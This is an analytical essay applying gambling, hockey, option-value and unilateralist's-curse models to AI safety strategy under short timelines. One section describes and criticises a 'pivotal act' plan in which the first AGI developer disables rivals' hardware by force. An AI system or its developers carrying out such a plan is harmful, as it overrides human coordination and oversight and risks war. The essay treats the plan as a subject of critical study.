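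In *How to Gamble If You're in a Hurry*, Ekhad and Zeilberger (2011) consider a gambler who wins each round 60% of the time and wants to double 100 dollars. Staking everything at once, known as bold play, works 60% of the time. Staking about a tenth of his money each round works 99.99% of the time and takes about 45 rounds on average, compared with 500 for one-dollar bets. Ekhad and Zeilberger call bold play "way too risky" for a gambler with good odds, even one in a hurry.

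Even at bad odds, whether bold play is optimal depends on the details of the game. *Controlling a Process to a Goal in Finite Time* proves that it remains optimal under a time limit in a version of the game with continuous betting. But Chen, Shepp and colleagues (2005), in *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos*, discuss a debtor whose debt grows with every bet. Bold play is not always his best strategy, although he seems to have even more reason to finish quickly.

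Someone who thinks careful AI safety work gains ground on average is like a gambler with good odds. If their timelines shorten, they should make fewer and larger bets, but seldom stake everything on one. A funder who makes six-month grants and has two years left still has four rounds. Someone who thinks the field loses ground even when it works carefully is like a gambler playing roulette, where the odds are bad. They should have favoured bold bets even when they thought AI was thirty years away, because their reason for boldness is pessimism about the work, not a short timeline.

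### Pulling the goalie

Ice hockey coaches face this kind of choice when their team is losing near the end of a game and they can replace the goalie with an extra attacker. Asness and Brown (2018), in *Pulling the Goalie*, estimated the effects from a season of National Hockey League games. With both goalies on the ice, each team had a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. Pulling the goalie raised a team's chance to 1.97% and its opponent's to 4.30%. This triples the team's scoring rate but multiplies its opponent's by more than six, so on average it makes the score worse for the team.

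Pulling the goalie is still the right move for a team that is behind late in a hockey game, because losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one. Asness and Brown worked backward from the end of the game in ten-second steps, asking at each step whether the team would do better with its goalie on or off. They found that a team should pull its goalie with 6 minutes 10 seconds left if it is one goal down, 13 minutes left if it is two down, and 23 minutes 40 seconds left if it is three down. Teams usually waited until there was about a minute left.

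The gamble is also reversible. If a team that is two goals down has pulled its goalie and scores with ten minutes left, it should put him back, then pull him again with 6 minutes 10 seconds left if it is still behind. Playing without him before then would risk conceding another goal when the team still has a fair chance of equalising without the extra attacker.

How early to gamble depends on how many chances are left, not how much time. If every scoring rate doubled, a team one goal down should wait to gamble until about three minutes were left, and if every rate halved, it should gamble with more than twelve minutes left. A two-year timeline leaves few chances for a campaign that gets one legislative session a year, but many for a research group that can run an experiment every week.

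Asness and Brown also tested how much their advice depended on the team's chance of scoring without a goalie. Waiting until the last minute to pull the goalie became roughly optimal only when they cut that chance by 60%. This is much better evidence of excessive caution than Campos's impression of people in AI governance, but it concerns hockey coaches, who play under a rule that makes all defeats equal and can estimate their odds from thousands of goals.

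### When the slow route can no longer finish

Campos and Ace assumed that the strategies a short deadline rules out are the less risky ones. Carnehl and Schneider's *On Risk and Time Pressure* (2021) analysed a problem in which that is true. An entrepreneur has to reach a milestone by a fixed date. She can work on her first idea, which could succeed quickly but may be fundamentally flawed, or look for an alternative, which would then take time to turn into a solution.

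An earlier version, *Aspiration, Inspiration and Perspiration* (Schneider and Wolf, 2019), is simple enough to put numbers on. It compares a slow route, which takes two steps but always works eventually, with a quick idea, which takes one step but may never work. Suppose each step takes a year on average, with a constant chance of being completed at any moment, and the quick idea has a 30% chance of being sound. With three years left, the slow route succeeds 80% of the time and the quick idea 29%. With one year left, the figures are 26% and 19%. The two are equally likely to succeed with about eight months left, and with six months left the quick idea is ahead, at 12% to 9%.

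Here lack of time alone justifies the riskier choice, even if the entrepreneur isn't behind anyone. But it does so only once she has too little time left to finish the slow route. An actor who makes this argument about AI should be able to name the slow option, say how long it would take and show that it won't be ready in time.

Carnehl and Schneider also found a reason not to start with the quick idea. In their model, an optimistic entrepreneur with plenty of time tries the quick idea first, hoping to finish early and save effort. They call this a false start because it delays her search for alternatives until she has less time to use them, which lowers her overall chance of success. With a tighter deadline, she may look for an alternative first, because she knows it will be useless unless she finds it soon. Shorter timelines can therefore be a reason to do the slow thinking first, as long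 as there is still time to use the results.

### When the default is disaster

People who expect AI to cause human extinction might say that they are in the hockey team's position, because nothing they do could make the result worse. That would be true only if the default were certain. Suppose humanity has a chance s of surviving without some action. The action has a chance a of making survival certain and a chance b of making it impossible, and otherwise changes nothing. The change in the chance of survival is then

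a(1 − s) − bs

so the action helps if a/b is greater than s/(1 − s). When survival is as likely as not, the action has to be more likely to save the world than to doom it. When the chance of survival is 5%, it only has to be one nineteenth as likely to do so. Pessimists can therefore justify gambles that look appalling to everyone else, and if their estimate is right, the gambles really do help.

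High-variance bets can do great harm if they rest on too low an estimate of the chance of survival. An action with a 2% chance of saving the world and a 20% chance of dooming it would raise the chance of survival by 0.9 percentage points if that chance was otherwise 5%, but lower it by 9 points if it was 50%. Someone who gives the two estimates equal weight should expect the action to lower the chance of survival by about 4 points. Shorter timelines affect this calculation only as far as they change the chance of survival without the action, or the action's chances of saving or dooming the world.

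### Yudkowsky's case against desperate schemes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic people in the field, argued against this kind of gamble. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. In April 2022 he wrote that humanity was almost certain to fail at alignment and should try to "die with dignity". He thought the chance of survival was so close to zero that doubling it would make no visible difference, and he wanted people to have a goal they could still make progress towards.

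He measured dignity in log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, and each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Going from 1% to 2% adds about one bit, as does going from 50% to 67%. If people first settle on a single probability of survival for each plan, log odds rank the plans in the same order as the probabilities.

The ranking can change if they average the bits instead. A gamble that turns a 1% chance of survival into either 3% or 0.1%, with equal probability, raises the average chance to 1.55% but loses 0.86 bits on average. Anyone who tried to maximise average dignity at such low odds would reject some gambles that make survival more likely. Yudkowsky did not propose this, and his case against desperate schemes does not depend on it.

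He was answering people who reason that they should act as if their scheme will work, because if it can't, everyone is dead anyway. In his view, they are choosing to live inside a "comfortable improbability" instead of the real world. He thought people rarely stop at one such assumption. They assume away each new unpleasant fact for the same reason, and the chance that all their assumptions hold keeps shrinking. If a scheme needs four independent assumptions to hold and each has a 30% chance, it works about 0.8% of the time. If the chance of survival by default is 5%, the scheme is worth trying only if its chance of dooming everyone is below about 15%. A planner who counts just one of the four assumptions would put the chance of success at 30%, and would go ahead even if failure always meant doom.

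Yudkowsky also thought that untested plans are much less likely to succeed than they seem. He wrote that in an unfamiliar and hostile field, a plan that looks certain to succeed in theory might have a 50% chance in practice, and one that looks 40% likely to succeed has no chance. He supported this with comparisons to rocketry and computer security rather than a record of past plans, so there is little reason to trust the exact figures. Discounting all untested plans also lowers the odds of careful ones, which he thought were nearly hopeless too. The argument counts against desperate plans only if they deserve a larger discount.

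He gave a reason to think they do. The people who propose them tend to dismiss objections by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise, so the schemes that survive are the ones nobody examined properly, and in his experience they are usually harmful. This is plausible, and it resembles the unilateralist's curse, though he did not list any cases. (People can also use despair as an excuse for what they already wanted to do.)

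His last objection was that desperate schemes take people and money away from better work. If humanity survives, he expected it to be because something unforeseen made the problem easier. Only people who were still thinking clearly, trusted one another and had useful skills could take advantage of it. A scheme that exhausts or discredits them reduces the small chance that remains, which is a loss in the formula above however small s is.

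Dubins and Savage recommend bold play at roulette, where a large stake gets the same odds as a small one. Yudkowsky's pessimism makes his position look similar, but their theorem doesn't apply if, as he thinks, desperate schemes have worse odds than patient work. A roulette player also risks only his own money, whereas a campaigner who discredits AI safety damages the credibility of everyone working on it.

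### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish agreed with Yudkowsky's strategy but disliked the slogan, which made him think of a terminally ill patient giving up peacefully. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he took his alternative from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is losing badly can't win by limiting the damage, and does better to work out which cards, known as "outs", could still win the game and to play as if one of them will come.

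This sounds like the reasoning Yudkowsky rejected, but Ladish tried to distinguish the two. Ladish told readers not to assume that one clever scheme would work, and said playing to one's outs might mean spending most of the time looking for them. He also rejected violent plans as unlikely to succeed. But he thought any successful plan would need several things to go right, and that people could reasonably work on one of them even if the others seemed unlikely.

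The models support that distinction. A losing hockey team can safely plan on scoring, because it will lose anyway if it doesn't score. But if it plans on one particular player scoring from one particular spot, it gives up its other ways of equalising. So before assuming something unlikely about AI, a person should ask whether humanity could survive if the assumption were false. If it could, acting on the assumption may destroy the other ways of surviving.

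One commenter objected that a card player knows what is in the deck, while nobody knows all the ways in which AI might turn out well, so people who play to the outs they can think of may unknowingly ruin other outs. Another commenter pointed out that one of the outs may be that the position is less bad than it looks. For example, if three of the 40 cards left in a player's deck would win at once, staking everything on the next draw gives a 7.5% chance of winning. If a sound defence would give a 10% chance because the opponent may be weaker than feared, the player should defend.

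A third commenter doubted that the slogan would work for a large group. A hundred people who each chose their own out would often interfere with one another. A gambler or a hockey coach doesn't have this problem, because one person makes all the decisions for their side.

The first commenter also argued that it is much easier to devise a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so a few reckless readers could outweigh many sensible ones. Ladish agreed that this was a legitimate concern but thought a shortage of good plans was the bigger problem. He added that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, citing Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. That is not much reassurance, because even a bungled plan can kill people and turn the public against everyone else working on the problem.

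## What if a hasty mistake cannot be corrected?

A hockey coach who pulls the goalie too early can put him back on the ice, but a developer that publishes an AI model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) cannot recall them once other people have copied them. Waiting before an irreversible action has an extra benefit, which economists learned to measure in the 1970s.

### What an irreversible action has to beat

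Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the choice between developing a piece of land and preserving it. Development is permanent, while preservation leaves both choices open until people know more about the land's value. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open in this way. Claude Henry published the same idea that year.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, set out the argument in two periods. The decision-maker chooses whether to act in the first period and learns the later benefits at the start of the second. If B₁ is the second-period benefit of having acted and B₀ the benefit of having held back, then

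option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

This is the value of information again, and it is never negative, but only someone who has held back can collect it.

Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring a benefit of 10 this year. From next year on, the published weights would bring either a further benefit of 60, because researchers use the model well, or a loss of 40, because criminals exploit it. The two outcomes are equally likely, and after a year the developer will know which to expect. Publishing now has an expected value of 10 + 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 20. If the developer ignored what it would learn, it would value waiting at 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 10, so publishing now would look better by 10. But a developer that waits will publish only if it expects the benefit, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 60 = 30, which is 10 more than publishing now.

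The option value is therefore 30 − 10 = 20. Publishing now would be the right choice only if it looked better by more than 20, and it looks better by only 10. If the developer could withdraw the model after bad news, publishing now would be worth 10 + 30 = 40, and there would be no reason to wait.

Some economists use "option value" differently, to mean the amount a decision-maker gains from being able to postpone, which here is 30 − 20 = 10. Fisher treated the two values as equivalent, but Traeger (2014) distinguished them in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. The 20 is the threshold that publishing now has to meet, and the 10 is what the developer loses by rushing.

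A deadline weakens the case for waiting. If it arrives at a constant rate and publishing after it does no good, waiting a year is worth 27 when the deadline is expected in ten years and 18 when it is expected in two. Publishing now is still worth 20, so the developer should wait in the first case and publish in the second. The two choices are equally good when the deadline is expected in about two and a half years. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gave the general rule for investors, which is to commit only when deferring loses more than the information gained by waiting is worth.

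Failing to act can also have irreversible effects. The economist Robert Pindyck points out in *What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change* that carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions early, but that money spent on cutting them can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait. The value of keeping options open favours whichever choice preserves more of them, and sometimes that means acting. If a developer protects its model weights too heavily, it can relax the protection next year, but it can't reverse a theft that stronger protection would have prevented. In this case, uncertainty is a reason to act at once, even for someone who expects AI to take decades.

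### Less time for repairs

People usually cite short timelines as a reason to act sooner, but short timelines also leave less time to correct a mistake. If noticing and undoing a mistake takes r years, and the expected time left is m years, the chance of finishing before the deadline is e^(−r/m).

| Time needed to notice and undo the mistake | 10 years left | 2 years left | 6 months left |
|---|---|---|---|
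| 1 month | 99% | 96% | 85% |
| 6 months | 95% | 78% | 37% |
| 2 years | 82% | 37% | 2% |

Being unable to correct a mistake can turn a sensible experiment into a bad one. Suppose an action has a 40% chance of gaining 100 and a 60% chance of doing harm. The harm is a loss of 20 if the actor repairs it before the deadline and 100 otherwise, and repairs take two years. With an expected ten years left, the action is worth 19, so trying it and fixing whatever goes wrong is a reasonable policy. With an expected two years left it is worth −2, and with half a year −19. The odds of success are the same in all three cases, but with less time left, the actor is less likely to finish repairs before the deadline.

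In the earlier examples, a deadline reduced the value of waiting but not the value of acting. When an action may need correcting later, a deadline can reduce both. Someone with a two-year timeline who says "we can always fix it later" is counting on time they don't expect to have.

The effect is reversed for harm that stops at the deadline, so short timelines make such mistakes less serious. A badly chosen grant might waste one salary a year until the funder notices and ends it two years later. If the money will be of no use after the deadline, the expected waste is 1.8 salaries with ten years left, 1.3 with two years and 0.5 with half a year. Short timelines make a mistake more serious if it affects how the arrival of advanced AI goes, as stolen weights or a badly designed law might.

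Anyone acting in a hurry has good reason to prefer actions whose faults appear quickly and that are easy to stop. A funder can pay for six months instead of three years, and a developer can offer a model through its own servers, where it can withdraw access, before deciding whether to publish the weights. Both take much less time than a long study beforehand.

### When anyone can act alone

The discussion so far has assumed that one actor makes the decision. When several people could each take the same irreversible step, they face the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that the curse arises even if everyone involved wants only the common good.

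In their model, each of N actors estimates the value of an action. The estimate is the true value plus a random error, and the errors are independent. Each actor goes ahead if their own estimate is positive. If a harmful action fools any one actor with probability p, the chance that it fools at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose an action has a true value of −1, and each actor's estimate of that value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor will wrongly judge the action to be good 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so is about 50% with four actors and 82% with ten. This happens even if no actor is biased, because the highest of many estimates is usually too high.

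Haste makes this worse if it makes people's estimates less accurate. If skipping checks doubles the standard deviation of the errors, the chance that one of the ten goes ahead rises from 82% to 98%. If careful checks halve the standard deviation, the chance falls to 21%. An actor who skips a check because it would only slightly improve their own decision may overlook how much difference it would make if all ten ran it.

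The same selection affects beliefs about how much time is left. If ten people make unbiased, independent guesses, the shortest will on average be about one and a half standard deviations too short, and the person who made it has the most reason to act first. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case that fits this. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to judge whether he was wrong to speak.

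They are more confident about Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. He expected "a few rabbits" to do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

In practice, errors are seldom independent, because people who worry about AI read the same forecasts and talk to one another. If all ten actors made the same error, the chance of a harmful action would fall back to 16%, but none of them would learn anything by consulting the others. The curse is strongest among people with different evidence, who also have the most to learn from one another.

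### What the remedies cost in time

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone by sharing their evidence and reasoning, raising their own standard for acting, or leaving the decision to the group or to somebody it has chosen. The next table shows the results of applying versions of these methods to four actors with the same errors as before. The harmful action has a true value of −1 and the good one 1.

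| Rule | Harmful action goes ahead | Good action goes ahead | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own estimate | 50% | 99.9% | None |
| One chosen person decides | 16% | 84% | Little, once the group has chosen |
| Each acts only if their estimate is above 1 | 9% | 94% | Almost none |
| At least three of the four must vote in favour | 1% | 88% | Enough to find everyone and hold a vote |
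| All four pool their evidence | 2% | 98% | The most |

Pooling evidence gives the best results overall, but it is slow, the actors may not know who the others are, and they may still disagree afterwards. It is also dangerous when the disputed action is to release the information they would have to share.

Raising one's own standard takes almost no time. An actor asks what the action is probably worth if everyone else who could take it has decided not to, because their own decision matters only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best standard for actions whose true values follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1. With two actors, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1. The calculation requires a guess at the number of other actors, and real choices can rarely be quantified this precisely. But a person who has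 no time to consult anyone can still allow for the possibility that they are the most optimistic, and in this example that prevents most of the harm.

Where a law or custom exists, deferring to it is also quick. But national laws do not solve the problem between countries, because the most optimistic country can permit what the others forbid. An actor can also imagine how the others would vote and abide by that result. This takes minutes, though people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them.

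Setting up a new procedure takes longer. In mid-1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could settle the safety questions together, which they did at the Asilomar conference in February 1975. If a similar process took seven months, the chance of the deadline arriving first would be 6% with an expected ten years left and 25% with two. A 25% risk is serious, but the group would still probably finish in time.

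The curse can also prevent good actions when any one actor can block them. Bostrom and colleagues mention treaties that take effect only if every signatory ratifies them. A pause in AI development that needs every leading developer to join would have the same weakness. If the pause had a true value of 1 and ten developers judged it with the errors above, the chance that at least one of them wrongly refused would be 82%. A group that wants to prevent rash action should therefore not simply give everyone a veto.

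### The objection from successful mavericks

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues against the principle from the historical record. Bostrom and colleagues conceded that many advances came from people whose contemporaries opposed them, and that it is not at all clear their principle would have done more good than harm in the past. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most people with access to the documents presumably thought he shouldn't.

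Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people remember the successes of independent action better than its failures. They also suggest that earlier societies were so hostile to independent action that the unilateralist's curse may have offset a bias against it. They think this bias has weakened in modern science, which awards prizes for originality and for being first. The historical record is also a poor guide to the largest risks, since it could not include a unilateral mistake that killed everyone.

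*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse mainly affects people who do not allow for their own fallibility, though informal discussions often treat it as a flaw in all groups whose members can act alone. This is consistent with the table, where a higher standard cuts the risk from 50% to 9% without any communication. The curse is still a concern with people who say there is no time for second thoughts, because they may not make that allowance.

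### Planning a pivotal act

The most extreme proposal for acting alone in AI is the "pivotal act", a single step large enough to put the world on a safer course. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch criticised one version, in which the first team to build safe AGI would use it to shut down every other AGI project by force, for example through hacking, threats, or tiny robots that destroy computer hardware. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought the team should do this.

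Their argument starts from two claims that Critch accepted. The first is that AGI could cause human extinction if its developers do not align it very carefully. The second is that if one group builds it safely while the world lets other projects continue, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe version. They concluded that the first group must destroy its rivals' hardware. Critch replied that this does not follow, because the group does not have to do everything itself. He argued that well before AGI, a leading company will probably develop abilities that surprise people, and it can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

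He also thought that planning such an act does harm years before anyone carries it out. A company with this plan has to hire people who will accept a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, so other institutions will not want to work with it and its own staff will come to distrust one another. Rival developers will fear an attack and race harder. If the team obtains a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them. Critch did want humanity to have ways to disable hardware if an AI system got out of control, but he did not want AGI developers to be the ones planning to build them.

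One commenter replied that people favour pivotal acts because they are much more pessimistic about persuading institutions, not because they have made a logical mistake, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. In the LessWrong discussion of Critch's post, a critic told him that whether planning a unilateral act causes problems is not the question that matters for strategy, because such a plan could still be the best one left if everything milder would fail. Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, quotes Yudkowsky, who thought milder measures would fail. He argued that a weak intervention might stop one laboratory from destroying the world, but another would do it six months or a year later.

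If coordination needs five years and AGI is two years away, the pessimists are right that Critch's route will probably fail. But that does not make their own plan likely to succeed, because it needs the first AGI to be safe, its developers to know that it is, and an attack on computer hardware around the world to work without starting a war. The plan is also subject to the unilateralist's curse: if several developers have such a plan, the one that carries it out will tend to be the one that most overestimates the safety of its own system. Adopting the plan would also cause fear and racing immediately, while any benefit would come only if the developer won the race.

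Critch's follow-up proposed reaching the same outcome through many smaller acts by different people and institutions. He acknowledged that this needs more coordination, but expected it to involve less extreme risks. Anthropic's request that Congress consider a wait of 60 to 90 days is one such act, though it came more than four years after Critch wrote.

Another commenter on the original post suggested speeding up coordination by preparing before anyone agrees on what to do. In early 2020, for example, somebody who already knew the regulators and had vaccine factories and emergency trial designs ready would have found it much easier to get rapid approval.

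### Building capacity and delaying binding rules

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends this kind of preparation to governments: avoiding heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. Winter and Bullock call the approach radical because they would have governments spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on it.

Their case depends on four assumptions. AI might bring a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. A technology with AI's military importance will need some government oversight. Building the capacity for that oversight will take years, so governments can't wait until the systems exist to start.

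Much of what they propose is cheap for developers:

- Companies would report safety information to governments, and outside auditors would eventually check it. An abandoned American reporting rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.
- The law would protect employees who report serious dangers, even if their employer had broken no law.
- Governments would fund model testing, set security standards for AI companies and hire experts, perhaps including a reserve that they could call on in an emergency.

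The harder binding rules are to undo, the more option value supports delaying them. The Centre for Future Generations, in *The closing window for AI governance*, notes that the European Union's AI Act took more than three years to pass and will be difficult to amend. Winter and Bullock give an example of how quickly a rule can go out of date. A 2024 California bill, vetoed by the governor, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model.

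The strategy is harder to defend with only one or two years left. Suppose it takes three years to build enough capacity and three more to pass a law. The next table gives the chance of finishing before a deadline that arrives at a constant rate.

| Plan | 10 years left | 2 years left | 1 year left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build capacity, then pass a law | 55% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Do both at the same time | 74% | 22% | 5% |
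| Adopt a simpler measure that takes one year | 90% | 61% | 37% |

Winter and Bullock partly agree, writing that if such AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing, preparation may no longer be enough and governments may have to regulate. But they are vague about when that point comes. A reader of Bullock's July 2026 summary of the essay said the harder problem is deciding when to use the option. If the deadline is one or two years away, a government that waits for clear evidence before starting to legislate will not finish in time.

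Their willingness to spend almost without limit does not solve this. They argue that even a 5% chance of a useful result would justify a measure's cost many times over. That may be true of money, but legislators also have limited time and attention, so a government with one year left has to choose which measures to push first. Reporting rules and emergency hiring should come early because they can start quickly and are easy to change. A large new agency is a poor choice if only a year remains, but it is still worth starting because the deadline may turn out to be much later.

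Their proposal for "if-then" rules, which take effect only after a stated event, fits a short deadline better than the others. A legislature could pass a law now that requires developers to stop training if tests show that a model can carry out AI research without human help. Debate over the law would then happen before the emergency instead of during it, and the law would place little burden on companies if the event never happened. Choosing the trigger is difficult, as the Californian bill shows, and a government would still need people who could tell when a model had met it.

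Winter and Bullock leave out wider emergency powers, the fastest tool a government has, because they fear abuse. They cite the American government's use of such powers to punish Anthropic during a contract dispute. A government with ten years to prepare might manage without these powers, but one with only a year or two may have to choose between having powers it could abuse and being unable to act in time. An expiry date would reduce the danger, because a power that lapses after a year can end without a new law, and Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

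## What should someone do who does not know how much time is left?

A government deciding whether to give itself emergency powers cannot find out whether it has one year left or ten. It can still choose sensibly by working out what an action would achieve on each timeline and weighting each result by the probability of that timeline:

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + …

Here p₁ is the probability of the first timeline, and v₁ is how much better or worse the action would be than doing nothing if that timeline is correct.

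Suppose a bold campaign would be worth +10 if AGI comes before 2030 and −8 if it comes later. If p is the probability that AGI comes before 2030, the campaign's expected value is 10p − 8(1 − p), or 18p − 8, which is zero when p is about 44%.

| Probability of AGI before 2030 | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the campaign | −2.6 | −0.8 | +1.0 | +2.8 |

Someone whose probability rises from 30% to 40% should still turn the campaign down, but at 50% they should accept it.

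The campaign breaks even when the probability of the short timeline is L/(G + L), where G is the gain on the short timeline and L is the loss on the long one. If the loss were 2 instead of 8, the campaign would be worth running at any probability above 17%, and if it were 30, at any probability above 75%. A good alternative also raises the required probability. If the same people could do something worth 3 regardless of when AGI arrives, the campaign's expected value would have to exceed 3 instead of 0, which takes a probability above 61% with the loss back at 8.

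Someone who thinks there is a 55% chance of AGI before 2030, but then treats its arrival by then as certain, will value the campaign at 10 when it is worth 1.9. They would be right to run the campaign, but might spend five times too much on it.

### Costs that fall late

Hasty actions often bring benefits quickly and do harm later. Suppose a group exaggerates to win a vote, which brings an immediate benefit of 5 units. Two years later people notice, and the lost trust then does 2 units of harm a year until the deadline. If the deadline arrives at a constant rate and the expected time left is m years, the expected harm is 2 × m × e^(−2/m) units.

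| | 10 years left | 2 years left | 6 months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from winning the vote | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expected cost of lost trust | 16.4 | 1.5 | 0.02 |
| Net result | −11.4 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

As with the badly chosen grant, a person with short timelines can reasonably worry less about a cost that stops at the deadline. But few people are sure enough of short timelines to ignore that cost. Someone who thinks the two-year and ten-year cases are equally likely should expect a cost of 8.9, which is more than the gain of 5, so they should hold back. Only someone who gives the ten-year case less than a 24% chance should go ahead.

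The calculation also assumes that trust is worthless after the deadline. If people still have to decide how to use advanced AI once it exists, a group they don't trust will have less influence over those decisions.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, worried that AI companies would sacrifice their principles to please whoever is now in power, and that people in AI safety would do the same to please whichever companies are now leading. Such a compromise might prove worthwhile if transformative AI arrives under the present American administration, which Ord thought possible but unlikely. If it arrives in the late 2030s, several administrations later, the people who compromised may have gained nothing.

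### Which timelines offer the most leverage?

The values in the rule depend on leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline is correct. A person choosing what to work on should weight each timeline by its probability multiplied by their leverage on it.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, questions whether short timelines offer the most leverage. People often assume they do because fewer people will have time to work on the problem and the risk of an AI takeover is higher. The note compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

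Taylor and MacAskill point out that preventing a takeover is worth only as much as the future it saves. The value of such work is therefore

reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if there is no takeover

To estimate the second term, they assume that most of the future's value lies in outcomes close to the best possible, and multiply the chances of clearing four obstacles to those outcomes. Each chance is conditional on humanity having avoided a takeover and cleared the obstacles listed above it. The table lists Taylor's estimate first and MacAskill's second.

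| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They do not fix their values too early or fail to bargain with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
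| Product | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

(The note gives 0.14 for Taylor's 2045 product, but her four estimates multiply to 0.16. The order of the three dates is the same either way.)

Both authors put the highest value on 2035, and the first row shows the main reasons. If AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, progress may be so fast that one company or government gains an overwhelming lead. Taylor puts the risk of a coup in a dominant United States at 22% in that case. For 2045 she puts it at 7%, but the chance that China is the dominant power rises from 10% to 50%, and she thinks extreme concentration of power is about 50% likely if China is dominant.

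Taylor and MacAskill conclude that the future is worth 30% to 50% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one. So someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline would need to reduce it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline to have more leverage there. This comparison deliberately leaves out how likely each date is. Someone who thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027 would need to reduce the risk by about 2.6 to 3 times as much on the 2027 timeline to justify focusing on it.

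According to the note, experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably meet the bar for focusing on short timelines, because skilled people would be scarce and there would be no time to train more. Funders probably do not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a hurry. On a longer timeline they would have more projects to fund, and perhaps more time in which to pay for AI systems to do research. For work that aims to improve the future rather than to prevent a takeover, such as guarding against coups, the note tentatively favours focusing on timelines around 2045, because humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover on those timelines and the improvements are therefore more likely to matter.

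These numbers are guesses, as Taylor and MacAskill say themselves. They initially expected the future to be most valuable on long timelines, and they write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put short timelines first. Their lasting contribution is the second term in the formula. Because of it, anyone who argues for a risky act because it reduces takeover risk in 2027 also has to ask what kind of future the act would leave behind. A scheme that prevents takeover by giving a dozen people control of the world fails on the first row of the table.

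### When will the important decisions be made?

*Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) gives short timelines much more weight. It proposes that planners stop treating the arrival of AI as a deadline and ask when important decisions will be made, since people will make them both before and after AI reaches any particular milestone. The figures come from a conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who endorsed roughly the shares in the second column below. The post multiplies each share by a leverage estimate and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

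| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13% |

The leverage figures reflect two of Greenblatt's arguments. If timelines are longer, many more people, including world leaders, will work on the problem, so each person's contribution will matter less. If timelines are short, it is easier to target work well, because the leading companies, techniques and politicians will probably be the ones people know today.

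The 44% depends heavily on the multiplier of 3. With a multiplier of 2, the weight on the years before 2029 would be 34%, and with a multiplier of 1 it would be 20%. The multipliers are adapted from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey. tlevin concedes they may be "totally wrong", but thinks the arguments for higher and lower ratios are about equally good.

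They also seem to leave out Forethought's second term, the value of the future. If the multiplier of 3 covers only how much risk a person can reduce, and the future is worth 30% to 50% more on a 2035 timeline, the multiplier falls to between 2 and 2.3. The years before 2029 then get 34% to 37% of the weight, still more than twice their share of the important decisions. The two pieces therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, at least about people who can start work now.

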